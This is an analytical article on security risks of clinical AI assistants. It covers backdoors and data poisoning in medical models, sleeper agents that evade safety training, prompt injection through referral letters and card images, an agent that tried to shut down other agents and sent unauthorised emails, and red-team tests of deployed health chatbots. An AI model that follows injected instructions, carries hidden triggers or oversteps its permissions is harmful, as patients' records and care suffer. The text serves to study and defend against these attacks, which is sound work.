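Vendors openly sell scribes as a way to increase revenue. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collects some of the reported gains. According to the scribe's vendor, doctors' billable work at Riverside Health in Virginia rose 11%, and they documented 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments from Medicare Advantage. A study at Texas Oncology found that documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

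A higher billing code is not necessarily false. Busy doctors often leave long-standing conditions out of their notes, and a fuller note may justify a higher code that the doctor could have billed all along. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift towards higher-paying visit codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024, and concluded that the cause was probably documentation that follows billing rules more closely. Insurers are more concerned, and according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics firm linked to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimated about $2.3 billion in extra spending from more aggressive coding enabled by AI. An expert quoted in the article said the effect depends on how vendors tune the tools.

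Whether such a scribe is compromised depends on whether its codes are true and what the hospital knows. If the vendor tunes it to capture every genuine diagnosis, it is working properly. If it adds diagnoses that the visit doesn't support and the hospital knows, the hospital may be committing fraud, but the scribe is working as ordered. If the vendor hides that tuning from the hospital, the scribe is compromised, even though the hospital's income rises, because the vendor gains a product that seems to pay for itself while the hospital has to answer for the false claims.

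The hospital would struggle to tell which of these it had bought. Rising revenue is consistent with all three, and GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, warns that some tools may not keep recordings and transcripts, which limits how far a provider can check a note against the visit. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that clinicians remain legally responsible for correct coding. It also criticizes some insurers for automatically cutting payments for higher-level visits without reviewing the medical documentation. Such an insurer wouldn't find the false diagnoses either.

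### A sound model and a dishonest user

Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, asked three commercial models to alter details in sample doctors' notes. The models often complied, and people who reviewed a selection of the most convincing results accepted most of them as genuine. This is misuse rather than compromise, because nobody had tampered with the models and the user knew the notes were being altered.

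A clerk who told a clinic's assistant to add a friend's child to another patient's insurance policy would be misusing the assistant, but the assistant would not be compromised. It would be compromised if the clerk changed its standing instructions so that it made such entries while honest colleagues were using it. A log of who was signed in would then implicate those colleagues instead of the clerk.

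### A backdoor that nobody planned

Ordinary training can also leave a model with hidden behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure computer code and harmless conversations. In earlier work, training on the insecure code alone had made models give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including dangerous medical advice. Adding the harmless conversations seemed to prevent this, as fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard test questions were malicious. But when asked to answer in a format that resembled the code, a model whose training mixture was one-fifth insecure code gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time. Models trained first on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples could also still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

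The researchers deliberately chose the bad data, but they didn't design the trigger. A supplier could create such a trigger by accident. For instance, if a batch of carelessly completed insurance forms from one clinic got into the training data, a model might learn to write false entries only on forms that look like that batch. No one has tested that example. Developers may be able to reduce the problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports substantially fewer of these unintended backdoors when developers train with temporary add-on weights and remove them before release.

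An accidental backdoor does not meet the definition because nobody intended it, although a hospital might see the same behaviour. Including intent still makes sense because an attacker can choose which patients to target and adapt when a hospital adds a check. As in the example of the Portuguese-speaking asthma patients, a few well-chosen changes can distort a comparison more than many random ones.

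### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about compromised assistants rests on five premises, each with an obvious objection.

1. **Assistants can change these entries.** Some intake agents already write registration details straight into the EHR. Most hospital assistants, though, only draft text or read the chart, and a hospital can refuse write access to the fields that matter most.

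2. **Someone can put hidden behaviour into them.** *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes clinical models, built to predict deaths in hospital, that researchers backdoored without reducing their accuracy on clean records. Those researchers controlled the training, which few real attackers would, and predicting deaths is a different task from filling in a form.

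3. **Normal testing misses it.** *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoored agents completed nearly as many of their ordinary tasks as clean ones, so routine performance figures were not a reliable warning. A hospital could test differently, however. It could compare each entry with the insurance card or form it came from, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

4. **Staff and audits miss it.** Clinicians rarely know a patient's correct member number, and Practice Fusion's alert ran for almost three years. But many false entries give themselves away when an insurer refuses a claim or a parent rings to ask why a letter never came. Tampering on a scale that makes money might also be large enough for someone to notice.

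5. **The harm is serious, and the rules leave a gap.** A false proxy can expose a child's address, and a mixed-up record can lead to the wrong treatment, while regulators of medical software concentrate on clinical advice more than on registration. Against this, clinics can correct and resubmit many claims, and prosecutors reached Practice Fusion with an anti-kickback law that doesn't mention AI. They did so after the alert had already appeared 230 million times.

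## Backdoors and poisoned training data in medical models

Since 2021 researchers have repeatedly put hidden behaviour into the weights of medical models, which are much harder to inspect than Practice Fusion's code. In their experiments, tampered models gave false mortality predictions, bad medical advice or wrong labels for scans, and mostly performed as well as before on everything else. None of the experiments changed a birth date or an insurer, so they don't directly show that a tampered model could distort demographic or insurance records.

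### How one model learns two behaviours

Training reduces a model's errors across all its examples at once. Suppose a developer trains a model to read insurance cards, and nearly every example pairs a card with the right policyholder. A few examples share some distinctive feature and pair the card with the wrong policyholder. Training then tries to shrink a sum:

total error = error on ordinary examples + error on altered examples

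A model that always copies the card correctly has some error in the second term. A model that copies correctly except when the feature is present can bring both terms close to zero, so training tends to produce this behaviour if there are enough altered examples and the feature marks them reliably. The training procedure does not distinguish the malicious examples from the rest.

Data poisoning doesn't always produce a backdoor. If the altered examples have no feature in common, the model may learn the false behaviour for everyone. That harms more patients but is much easier to find, because anyone who tests the right subject will see it. Some of the best-known medical experiments are of this kind, and they are worth separating from the backdoor experiments when judging how well an attack would stay hidden.

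### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers usually judge a backdoor by two measures:

clean accuracy = ordinary inputs handled correctly ÷ ordinary inputs tested

attack success rate = triggered inputs that give the attacker's result ÷ triggered inputs tested

Suppose an intake agent fills in 1,000 ordinary forms and names the right policyholder on 980 of them, a clean accuracy of 98%. Testers who know the trigger then run 50 forms that contain it, and the agent enters the attacker's choice on 45, an attack success rate of 90%. An untampered agent might also score 98% on the ordinary forms, and it might enter the attacker's choice on one of the 50 triggered forms by mistake. Testers therefore need the untampered agent's rate on the triggered forms to interpret the attack success rate.

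A hospital normally sees only the agent's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because it doesn't know what the trigger is. If a clinic handles 20,000 registrations a year and 20 of them contain the trigger, a backdoor that works 90% of the time produces 18 false entries, while ordinary mistakes produce about 400. The agent's overall accuracy falls from 98% to 97.9%.

### Forecasts of death in intensive care

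Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, described what they believed was the first backdoor attack on health-record data. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The task was to predict whether a patient would die, using data from the patient's first 48 hours. The dataset had 17 measurements for each of 21,139 patients, including temperature, weight and oxygen saturation.

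The team altered up to 5% of the training records and tested three kinds of prediction model, none of them a language model. When they altered 5% and used the strongest version of the trigger, the backdoor worked at least 97% of the time. The models' scores on untouched records stayed about the same.

This experiment is less relevant to false records than it sounds. Joe and colleagues changed values in patients' charts to trigger the backdoor, and the damage was a wrong forecast. To use the backdoor on a particular patient, an attacker would have to alter that patient's chart, and someone with that much access could do plenty of harm without a backdoor.

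*BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested a backdoor attack on written notes instead of measurements. It used four language models from the BERT family, which are small by current standards and here only classified text. The team trained them on notes from 14,068 MIMIC-III hospital visits, again to predict death, and altered a fraction of the notes and their labels. When the trigger was present, the models gave the attacker's answer 88% to 91% of the time. In a further test on one model, the rate was about 90% whether the attack aimed to make dying patients look safe or the reverse.

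Clean accuracy is a poor measure for this task because 2,748 of the 3,107 visits in the test set ended with the patient alive, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 88% of the time. The backdoored model in that further test scored about 89%. Lyu and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who lived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The untampered models scored 0.76 to 0.83 and the backdoored ones 0.75 to 0.86. The backdoor lowered no model's score by more than 0.01 and raised one by 0.03.

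The result is fairly strong evidence that a supplier who controls training, as this team did, could hide a backdoor in a clinical model.

### False facts and bad advice

An attacker can corrupt a model without poisoning its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited finished models, changing about 1.1% of the weights to insert each of 1,025 false medical statements. The edited models repeated the falsehoods when the researchers reworded the question, and built on them in longer answers. Their general ability to predict text didn't change. In a separate test on Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, edits aimed at medical licensing questions changed 36% of answers.

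Han and colleagues worried about how hospitals and researchers share open models. One group downloads a model, adapts it and uploads the new version for others, so one edited copy could spread to many users. Unlike a backdoor, the false information edited into the model needs no trigger, so a pharmacist who asked about an affected drug would get the wrong answer every time.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the first and largest round of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of web text. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in The Pile, a popular public collection, with medical misinformation. The attack did not involve a backdoor. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical statements, yet they matched untampered models on the open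 benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical models. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, a modest effect from a tiny amount of text.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen for the models' answers. It compares each medical statement with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (R) with the share of alarms that were justified (P), was 85.7%:

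F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The calculated precision is about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. That seems tolerable for a tool that checks drug advice, but clinicians who see many false alarms may start to ignore the tool's alarms.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared two ways to corrupt advice. They either added a malicious instruction to the standing text that goes to the model with every question, or trained the model further on bad answers, which is called fine-tuning. They used 1,200 MIMIC-III discharge notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The model had to decide whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, what to prescribe and which tests to order. Both methods worked on every commercial and open model they tried, although one medical model followed the malicious instructions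 poorly. The results for GPT-4o were typical:

| Share of GPT-4o's answers that | Original model | Malicious instruction | Fine-tuned on good answers | Fine-tuned on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Suggest a harmful drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommend an MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The tampering would be hard to spot from these rates alone, because untampered models also disagree. The original GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while the original 70-billion-weight Llama-2 recommended it for 8%. A hospital could reasonably attribute a low rate to its choice of model.

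Yang and colleagues also used three medical question sets to compare versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on good answers with versions fine-tuned on bad ones. They concluded that the versions performed at the same level, which is mostly right, but in two of the nine comparisons the version trained on bad answers scored more than three standard errors lower. The larger drop was from 67.7% to 61.2%, on questions about research papers. A developer with a clean version for comparison might notice such a drop, but a hospital would rarely have one.

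Yang and colleagues used no separate trigger, so the fine-tuned models gave bad advice to patients in general. Twenty questions about vaccines would probably expose the problem. When asked to separate clean answers from malicious ones, GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate. Rewording the questions worked better, cutting the attack success rate of the fine-tuned GPT-4o by about 43% on average. But when the researchers included reworded questions in the malicious training, the reduction was only about 10%.

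### How much data an attacker needs

Poisoning five per cent of a hospital dataset means planting a few hundred or a thousand records, but planting five per cent of the web text used to train a large model would be impossible. For years, this made poisoning look like a problem for small models only.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 altered documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, while 100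 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success depended mainly on the number of altered examples. The models also kept their clean accuracy. They usually ignored inputs that only resembled the trigger (measured as near-trigger accuracy), which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

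In a training set of 260 billion tokens, the size used for the largest of Souly and colleagues' models, Alber and colleagues' 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much text as the 250 documents. An outsider may be able to plant either amount. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training collection.

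Yang and colleagues' attack, by contrast, needed a large share of bad examples, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect kept growing until about 75% of the training set was bad. The difference is probably due to the behaviour each attack was meant to produce. The main backdoor in the larger study only made the model produce gibberish, whereas Yang and colleagues' models had to give wrong advice and justify it convincingly for each patient. Souly and colleagues don't know whether complicated behaviour needs more altered data. They say this is untested for agents that take malicious actions in particular contexts, which would include an assistant that rewrites insurance entries.

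Adding clean training data can also make poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a trigger was present. These examples alone had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when about 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

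The likely explanation is that training has to decide which part of an example to link with the odd behaviour. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, the link tends to form with the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples contain the same task without the odd behaviour, so the trigger is the only thing left to explain it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the behaviour that the model shows on triggered prompts:

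L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples added, it is about 0.76, close to the measured 72%. The match is partly due to the chosen constants, and the formula doesn't explain why very large poisoned sets sometimes work by themselves.

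The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the same model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, and misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7% once they mixed in clean data. They tested small models and used no medical data. Still, the finding is a concern for a company that checks each clinic's forms separately before pooling them. A batch could look harmless when tested alone and still produce a backdoor in the pooled set, where the other clinics' forms provide the contrast. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source, such as distinctive templates, but they haven't tested whether this works.

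### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic installed a backdoor in language models and tested whether safety training, which follows a model's initial training, would remove it. The models usually wrote secure code, but wrote exploitable code when one detail of the prompt changed. The backdoor survived all three standard kinds of safety training that the researchers applied. One kind, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model to stop it, taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers called the backdoored models sleeper agents, and found that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

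That experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails. Later evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, at a rate that varied with how they had introduced it. They call the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors from poisoned web text survive safety training. In Dubiński and colleagues' work on insecure code, harmless examples hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

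Repairing backdoored models has had some success in medical imaging. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied four models that read chest X-rays or tissue slides. A hospital can adapt such a model with few resources by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Khan and colleagues trained the add-on with 32 labelled images per category and poisoned 5% of them. Across six datasets, the models then gave the attacker's label to 82% to 100% of images containing the trigger, excluding images whose true label was already the attacker's choice. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed close to normal, though it fell from 58.5% to 47.2% on one set of chest X-rays.

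A backdoored add-on could also work on a model it wasn't made for. Add-ons trained on MedCLIP, an X-ray model, stayed almost fully effective on the more general BioMedCLIP, but those trained on BioMedCLIP were much less effective on MedCLIP. People share add-ons through public repositories, so a hospital could import a backdoor without changing its main model.

To repair the damage, the researchers trained a new add-on on a small clean dataset and pushed it away from the suspect add-on. In the best case, the attacker's success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1%. But one tissue-slide model still gave the attacker's label to about two-thirds of triggered images on two datasets. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the attacker in this experiment wasn't trying to resist the repair.

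Another option is to look for backdoors directly. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes two detectors, one based on how a model distributes its attention over the words it reads and the other on the scores it gives to possible answers. Both require access to the model's inner workings or raw scores, which a hospital that rents a commercial model often doesn't have.

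### From predictions and advice to record entries

The backdoor mechanism probably carries over to record entries, because a language model fills in a form by generating text field by field, and it learns a policyholder's name the same way it learns any other text. The free-text experiments are the most relevant, since they show that a backdoor can do more than flip a yes-or-no forecast. Accuracy on clean inputs would probably hold up too, because the false entries would be rare. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that researchers already reuse shared clinical models to extract information from EHRs. This is fairly close to the work of an intake agent.

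The results on false medical facts don't carry over so easily to demographic and insurance records. A drug's maximum dose is the same for every patient, so a model can store it in its weights. The model reads Owen Pratt's birth date from his form, and no amount of bad medical advice on the web would alter it. To change it, a tampered assistant would need to have learned a rule such as "copy the form, except in these cases". The examples that teach form-filling come mainly from vendors, clinics and contractors, so we can infer little from the figure of 250 web documents about how hard it would be to corrupt an intake agent. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this route less.

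A false entry also has to be believable. A mortality model has two possible answers, so the attacker only needs to swap them. To replace Owen's mother with his father, Martin, as the policyholder, an intake agent would have to find Martin's details in the chart and fill in a member number that fits. Current models can easily do that when asked, but this doesn't show whether an attacker could train it in as hidden behaviour, or how many examples that would take. If Yang and colleagues are right that complex tasks need more poisoned data, the number could be much higher than 250.

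The experiments also stop at the model's output. What ends up in the record depends on what happens next:

false entries = registrations × share with the trigger × attack success rate × share that pass later checks

In a hypothetical clinic with 20,000 registrations, 20 forms contain the backdoor's trigger, and the attack succeeds on 90% of them, producing 18 false outputs. If the attack changes the member number and the software that queries the insurer rejects 15 of the false numbers, three remain in the records. If it changes the emergency contact, most of the 18 could remain, because no outside database holds the correct answer. The same attack success rate could therefore be a nuisance for one kind of entry and a lasting danger for another.

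Some of the defences would also need replacing. A knowledge graph can show that a drug doesn't treat a disease, but not that Owen's recorded birth year is wrong. Catching that error would require comparing the entry with the card or form it came from, as suggested earlier. This is easier in one respect than checking advice, because a birth date has a single right answer, while doctors can reasonably disagree about whether to order a scan. The comparison fails when the only source is an unrecorded phone call with a parent.

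None of these studies tested whether a backdoor could change the birth date, guardian or insurer in a patient's record. The closest experiments are on agents, such as those in *Malice in Agentland*. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) examined backdoors in four kinds of multi-step agent and concluded that a backdoor is mainly a property of the whole workflow, including the agent's memory. If so, a hospital that tested only the underlying model could miss a backdoor in the finished product.

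Researchers could test this directly with invented patients in a practice record system where the agent has permission to edit Patient and Coverage entries, which the tools in PhysicianBench don't allow. They could measure clean accuracy and attack success separately for each field, before and after the insurer's check. Finding no effect at all would be surprising, since writing a fixed wrong value is no harder than switching to German. The success rate for plausible, well-chosen false entries could be close to the 90% found for mortality forecasts or far below it.

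Poisoned training data is only one way to compromise a clinical assistant, and perhaps not the most likely one for an assistant already in use. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, malicious instructions in the material a tool reads are often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

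## Instructions hidden in the documents an assistant reads

In a prompt injection, someone puts text into material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose Owen Pratt's clinic receives a referral letter containing an instruction for any software that processes it to record his father as the holder of the family's insurance. A clerk would probably find the line odd and ring the sender, but an AI intake agent might make the change.

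### One stream of text

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one text. Developers usually mark where each document begins and ends, and they train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in a document. But the marks are also text, and models learn this priority as a tendency, which a persuasive document can sometimes overcome.

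Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation and that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for healthcare agents, likewise calls prompt injection a structural feature rather than a fixable bug.

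*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, which comes from the person using the assistant, from indirect injection, which arrives in something the assistant reads. A direct attacker needs a login or at least a chat window, but an indirect attacker may need only the clinic's fax number to send a document containing instructions for the assistant.

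Clinics routinely accept documents from people they have never met. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), a security company's case study, lists referral letters, imported PDFs, cardiology reports and dental images among the documents that could carry hidden instructions. Portal messages and faxes could also carry them, as could a treatment guideline if an outsider can edit the library the assistant searches. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* adds that instructions can sit in images, in a file's metadata or in characters that people can't see. The photograph of Owen's insurance card, which supplies his member number, could therefore carry instructions even if it looks normal to the clerk.

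### What lasts after the document is gone

Unlike a backdoor, prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker only needs to place text where the assistant will read it. The attack is also easier to undo at first, because the same model should behave normally if staff delete the letter and start a new session.

*Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes how an instruction in one clinician's note could make an assistant add a false diagnosis to a summary that another clinician requests later. An attack can also persist through an agent's memory. *Caging the Agents* recounts a case in which an agent's memory file linked to a document that an outsider could edit. The outsider later added instructions to the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails.

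If an injected instruction makes the intake agent enter Martin as Owen's policyholder, the Coverage resource will contain an ordinary name and no instruction. The authorisation assistant and the billing software would read it like any other entry. Deleting the letter would not correct the entry, and a scanner that looks for suspicious text would find nothing in it.

### How often models follow planted text

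Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 conversations between simulated patients and three small commercial models. Half contained no attack, and 3.7% of those produced an unsafe recommendation, according to in.gr's *Θεαματικά λάθη ιατρικής συμβουλής από πλατφόρμες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). With an attack, 94.4% did. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that the unsafe advice persisted through the rest of the conversation in over 80% of cases. In a further test on drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The researchers also tested general models without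 the extra safeguards a clinical product might have.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*) from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Only 1,226 of its 9,697 cases contain an attack, with 644 in the user's question and 582 in a retrieved document. The rest are ordinary or deliberately vague questions, which help to show whether a defence makes a model refuse harmless requests. In the document cases, the model always receives the planted text, so the results don't account for the chance that the search software would not have retrieved it.

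The team tested 13 open models, each with no defence and with four defences. Another model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, which gave two measures:

attack success rate = answers graded 2 or higher ÷ attacked cases

clinical harm event rate = answers graded 3 or higher ÷ attacked cases

MPIB's attack success rate therefore counts answers that are at least moderately harmful, not answers that obey the attacker. These are the results for six of the models, tested without any defence. The last three had extra medical training.

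| Model | Attack in question: success | Attack in question: severe harm | Attack in document: success | Attack in document: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
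| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Attacks hidden in documents succeeded equally often against Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but severe harm was more than 20 times as common with Llama. A hospital that compared only how often attacks succeed would rate the two models as equally safe.

Each percentage rests on few cases. Lee and colleagues graded 8,515 answers, which works out at 131 attacked cases for each combination of model and defence, apparently 67 with direct attacks and 64 with attacks hidden in documents. The severe harm figures for Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B would then represent one case and 24 cases, respectively. The grading model's verdict was unusable about 27% of the time, and the researchers counted those answers as harmful, so the true rates are probably lower.

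In MPIB, attacks hidden in documents did less damage than direct ones, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found the same pattern for medical agents across most of the models it tested. This is mildly reassuring, but MPIB grades clinical advice, not record entries. An attack that entered the wrong policyholder would probably get a low grade for clinical harm, even if that was all the attacker wanted.

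### Several agents reading the same record

Some experimental systems have several models discuss a case, partly so that one can catch another's mistake. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested whether this protects against injection. They inserted one passage arguing for a wrong answer into each of 591 exam cases, and counted how often a correct answer switched to the attacker's choice.

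With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). Discussion helps when the participants make different mistakes, but here they all read the same planted passage. With Llama, most of an MDAgents team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack and in almost two-thirds of those with one.

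Sakib and colleagues also reran MPIB's 582 document cases. About 29% of the answers from a single Qwen3.8-27B were at least moderately harmful, compared with 53% to 61% for the older Qwen models in the original test. Newer models may be harder to mislead, though the two studies used different grading models.

### Tests of products in use

Security companies have tested several deployed assistants, mostly by typing to them rather than planting documents for them to read. Mindgard, which sells such tests, examined the public chatbot of Doctronic, a telehealth company that also runs a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot repeated false claims about vaccines, tripled an opioid dose and recommended an illegal stimulant as a treatment. Mindgard reported the flaws in January 2026, and Doctronic's support desk twice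 closed the report.

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had not tested the Utah system, and Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says the Utah system only renews existing prescriptions for 190 listed drugs and checks doses against outside databases. If those rules work as he describes, a bad answer from the chatbot could not become a prescription. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, doctors were still reviewing every refill in July 2026, but Doctronic expected to end those reviews soon, and 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the programme.

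Most of the effects ended with the session. But *AI doctor's assistant swayed to change scrips*, Briefly's summary of press coverage, reports that the note Doctronic's software writes when it refers a case to a human clinician could carry a false dose forward. That note matters more for patient records than anything the chatbot told the testers.

Mindgard also got Heidi, a scribe that 1,250 emergency department staff use in New Zealand, to offer diagnoses and dangerous instructions well outside its role. Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that Heidi's head of security and New Zealand's public health service answered that the test exposed no patient data and affected nobody else. That is a fair reply to a test in which users could mislead only themselves, but it doesn't cover hidden instructions in a letter that mislead the scribe during somebody else's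 appointment. Heidi Health (2026) does ask researchers to report prompt injection and inputs that lastingly corrupt the information its AI draws on.

HiddenLayer's case study is closer to this danger. In autumn 2025 its researchers found that an imported medical document could take control of the output of a scribe that documented more than two million patients a week. An attacker could then have used a separate flaw in the vendor's PDF software to reach passwords, connections to EHR suppliers and two weeks of transcripts. The vendor held the usual security certifications, none of which required protection against prompt injection. HiddenLayer sells such protection, and outsiders can't check its account because it doesn't name the product. HiddenLayer doesn't report changing any patient's record, though stolen credentials might have made that possible.

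None of these tests involved a real attack on patients. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* found no publicly documented large healthcare data breach caused by an exploit specific to generative AI as of November 2025.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text to trust. In MPIB, a firmer standing instruction reduced severe harm from documents for Qwen-2.5 72B from 7.8% to 1.6%, probably from five cases to one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same defence raised document attack success from 57.8% to 75.0%. Having a small model clean up the user's question reduced severe harm from direct attacks on Qwen-2.5 72B from 65.7% to 50.7%, and no combination of model and defence did better.

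Filtering can also make an assistant less useful. With two of the filters combined, severe harm from documents fell from 53.1% to 37.5% for Meditron 70B, but its refusals of harmless questions rose from 16.0% to 33.6%. Qwen-2.5 72B refused no more than 3.8% of harmless questions under any defence, so a hospital would need to measure refusals for its own model.

Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences with one of their own, which checks clinical judgments against the patient's findings. These are some of the results for MDAgents with Llama:

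| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Markers around the record | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Detector that withholds an answer (PromptGuard 2) | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| Filter that removes suspect text (PromptArmor) | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Model trained to resist injection (Meta-SecAlign) | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 7.4% | 81.2% |

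Existing defences work best on text that gives orders. PromptArmor flagged none of MPIB's planted passages, which read like ordinary clinical recommendations. Even with the best existing defence, an invented expert opinion succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. The problem is worse for insurance records, because a planted letter could name Martin as the policyholder without giving any instruction.

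### Limiting what an assistant can change

David C recommends ordinary software limits that apply regardless of what the model produces. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, an agent reading a fax from an unknown sender could leave a message for staff but not edit Owen's record. An agent reading Carla's portal message could update her telephone number but not make someone else Owen's proxy.

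Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested such limits in an application that writes medical reports about invented patients. One agent originally had every tool. Kearns divided its work among several agents with fewer permissions, built their instructions on the server and added a list of permitted tools. Across five small commercial models, the success rate of attacks fell from 31% to 10% in retrieved records and from 42% to 25% in the free-text fields that clinicians fill in.

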